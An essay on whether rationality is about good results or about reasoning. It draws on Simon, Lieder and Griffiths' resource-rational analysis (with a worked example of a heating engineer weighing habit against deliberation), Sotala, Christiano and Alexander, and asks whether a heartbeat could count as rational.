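Simon was more interested in problems whose best answer people can't find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 60 million billion routes to choose from. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly two years. For such problems, Simon argued, a theory of rationality has to describe efficient ways of finding good answers. Mathematicians have since found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of places by inventing better procedures.

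Simon's definition includes the word "deliberation", but he isn't defending the narrow view. He says that a chess master's memory for patterns and her selective search are at the core of her procedural rationality, although the patterns come to mind without deliberation. So a good procedure can have parts that nobody consciously carries out.

### Ten minutes' thought

Thinking takes time that a person could spend on something else. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose taking this into account when we assess a method. They subtract the expected value of other uses of the time and attention from the expected value of the method's result. The rational method is the one that scores highest among those a human brain can carry out. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 has seven gambles to choose from. The lowest prize in the second is $5.50, so he takes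 it without looking at the remaining five. He may miss a better gamble, but he saves the time and attention he would have spent comparing them.

Suppose that a heating engineer's habitual first guess about a faulty boiler is right 90 per cent of the time, and that she is right 97 per cent of the time if she deliberates for ten minutes. She loses L minutes whenever her diagnosis is wrong, and she wants to lose as little time as possible. On average, she loses 0.10 × L minutes per boiler if she relies on habit and 10 + 0.03 × L minutes if she deliberates. Deliberating therefore saves time when 0.07 × L is more than 10, or when L is more than about 143 minutes.

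| Cost of a wrong diagnosis | Average loss with habit | Average loss with deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| 143 minutes | 14.3 minutes | 14.3 minutes |
| 480 minutes | 48 minutes | 24.4 minutes |

When a mistake would waste an hour, the engineer is rational to go with her first guess, even though she knows she would be right more often if she stopped to think. She ought to think when a mistake would waste a working day, and ten minutes of thought is clearly worthwhile when a mistake could fill a house with carbon monoxide.

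A defender of the narrow view can accept all of this, because it may be rational to rely on a habit that is not itself reasoning, just as it is rational to rely on a good thermometer.

### Who does the sum?

The engineer can't do this sum in front of every boiler. If it took her three minutes, then on faults where guessing loses her little time, the sum would lose her 50% more. She would also have to decide whether the sum was worth three minutes, which would take another sum, and the regress would begin again.

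Lieder and Griffiths avoid this by denying that people normally do the calculation. They think evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most of the problem, so a person can usually follow a simple rule without working out why it is a good one. She also has to choose which rule to follow, and for that she may need what they call "heuristics for choosing heuristics", which won't always lead her to a good rule. The engineer might have learned from expensive mistakes to slow down whenever a boiler is old. Slowing down is then a habit too, although it leads her to deliberate.

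She could also do the sum once, at home, for all the cheap faults together. If she has been thinking over every one of them, stopping will save her nearly six minutes on each, and she will make up the half hour spent on the sum after six boilers. An apprentice who copies her without knowing why will get the same results this year. But if a new contract doubles the cost of mistakes, she will start to think about some faults that she used to guess at, while he will keep guessing. Peirce made the same complaint about the logical machine.

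The 90 per cent also has to hold for the boiler she is looking at. In *Your intuitions are not magic* (2010), Kaj Sotala compares intuition to a statistical test used by someone who doesn't know its assumptions. If a small dose of a vitamin helps people and a large one harms them, a standard test for a straight-line relationship may find almost no connection between vitamins and health, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake. Sotala argues that people misjudge the frequency of different causes of death in a similar way, because they treat the deaths they read about in newspapers as a fair sample. Suppose the engineer meets a new make of boiler, on which her guesses are right only 60 per cent of the time and her considered diagnoses 90 per cent. She should now deliberate whenever a mistake would lose her more than 33 minutes, but her first guess may feel as certain as ever.

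Paul Christiano is more hopeful about intuition, even in subjects where people rarely find out whether they were right and where Kahneman and Klein would not expect it to become skilled. In his *Argument, intuition, and recursion* (2018), an economist uses a simple textbook model to work out how a tariff on steel will affect jobs. After enough such exercises, she can guess what the model would predict without doing the calculation. She then uses these guesses to work on harder questions, such as which changes to the model would alter its conclusion, and in time she learns to guess those answers too. Each argument relies on her intuitions, and its outcome corrects them. Rand also thought that deliberate thinking becomes automatic, but in Christiano's account the automatic judgements also make longer arguments possible.

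The economist's intuitions can't contain any truth that wasn't already implicit in the model's assumptions, so if the textbook is wrong about steel, she will reach the wrong answer faster. Christiano accepts this and says she should learn from real tariffs where she can. He also admits he has little empirical evidence that his method works.

### Could anyone be against it?

Alexander likes that Yudkowsky's definition leaves room for rules of thumb and intuition. Someone unsure whether to trust their gut or a long argument can try both a few times and keep whichever does better. But he notices that nobody can then be against rationality, since Gardner wants to succeed as much as Pinker does, and that it is therefore "vacuous to be in favor of it".

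Critics raise a similar objection to taking the effort of thinking into account. Bates, Sims and Jacobs argue that resource-rational analysis doesn't limit what may count as a constraint. A researcher free to assume any limit on memory or attention could make almost any mistake look like the best a person could do. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds the approach convincing as a method of studying the mind but not as a standard for judging people. Lieder and Griffiths themselves describe it mainly as a methodological device.

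In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton and a co-author go further, arguing that "winning" gives people very little guidance about what to believe or do. If rationality means never making a series of choices that is certain to leave you worse off, people with wildly different beliefs can all be rational. If it means doing what has worked in the past, you still need some reason to think that the present case is like the past ones. Going with your gut may work for judging people and fail for picking shares, and we can explain this only if we have some idea of why it works. If we defend that idea by its own past success, we need a further idea of why the success should continue, and so on. Even the preference for simple explanations can't rest on its record alone, because that record fits equally well with the hypothesis that simple explanations have always done best until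 today and will stop doing so tomorrow. Clifton and the co-author conclude that people must accept some principles because they find them compelling on reflection, without first showing that those principles lead to good results.

This seems to be a good argument against doing without such principles altogether. But the demand for results still has content, because people do break it. Some clinicians overrule a formula that has a better record than theirs, and many people keep looking for patterns in a random series. The essay *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* calls the slogan "a bit of a trap", but explains that it was aimed at people so attached to rituals of logic that they didn't notice when these got in the way of their goals.

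### The prospector's knack

If everyone wants to succeed, it is puzzling that people associate rationality with explicit reasoning more than with intuition. Alexander explains this with his last proposal, that rationality is the *study* of how to find the truth. He imagines a prospector with an amazing knack for finding diamonds, who can say only that a place feels as if it has them. A mining company should hire him at once, but he isn't a geologist. A geologist can explain that diamonds turn up where movements of the earth have pushed deep crust to the surface, and how to recognise such places. Other people can build on this knowledge, as they can't on a knack, by looking for further signs, digging down to the deep crust, or trying to reproduce its conditions in a laboratory.

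Alexander grants that theory can lag far behind practice. For centuries, doctors who believed in the four humours bled their patients, while village healers treated theirs more sensibly with herbs. He still thinks modern medicine could not have developed without the doctors' habit of theorizing. Pinker's tweet also makes more sense on this reading, because the claim that tradition serves people better than reason falls within the study of how to find the truth, and Gardner would have to defend it with evidence and argument.

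He acknowledges that the study of rationality might have almost no advantage over well-practised intuition, but he doubts this because research on biases has already corrected some mistakes. A forecasting contest also would not show who understands rationality best, just as asking Keynes, Hayek and Marx each to start a company would not show who was the best economist.

A larger problem is that people also call particular beliefs and choices rational, and by that they don't mean studying a subject. If eight of the last ten places that gave the prospector this feeling had diamonds, he has a very good reason to dig at the next one. He is in the same position as the doctor who has counted how often her worries were right. Conversely, someone could know all the research on biases and still spend his rent on lottery tickets. The proposal explains why the word "rational" makes people think of arguments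 and theories, but we can't use it to decide whether the prospector is rational to dig.

### The heart's record

Either a person's heartbeat is rational, or rationality requires more than good results. Her heart beats about 100,000 times a day and adjusts within seconds when she climbs the stairs. This serves her goal of staying alive without taking up any of her attention, and she would do far worse if she had to control her heartbeat by thinking.

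If rationality is a way of getting good results, one can accept that the heartbeat is rational. Biologists explain how animals look for food by asking what would be best for the animals, without supposing that they have worked it out. Cognitive scientists do much the same with people. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, points out that rational models tend to succeed best with vision and the control of movement, which are quick and involve no deliberation, so catching a ball may well be more rational in this sense than choosing a pension.

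This is a consistent way to use the word, but it has odd consequences. If a heart is rational when it beats well, it ought to be irrational when it beats badly, yet nobody thinks a man with an irregular heartbeat is being unreasonable, even in that one part of him. A good thermostat would be rational too. This use of the word would also give little support to Porterfield and Butler, because a heart with no mind behind it would get the same results.

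The alternative is to apply the standard only to judgements and choices. We could then assess the doctor's worry, the engineer's guess and the prospector's decision to dig by their results, but not the pulse. Results don't explain why the pulse is excluded, though, so the boundary has to depend on something else. The obvious candidate is whether a process responds to reasons.

Someone who cares only about results might also explain the boundary in terms of results. On this view, assessing a way of doing things is pointless unless the assessment could improve it, and telling a heart that it beats too fast has no effect. Yet doctors assess hearts and improve them with tablets. The engineer, by contrast, stops relying on her guesses about the new boilers when she learns that they are usually wrong, because that gives her a reason to stop.
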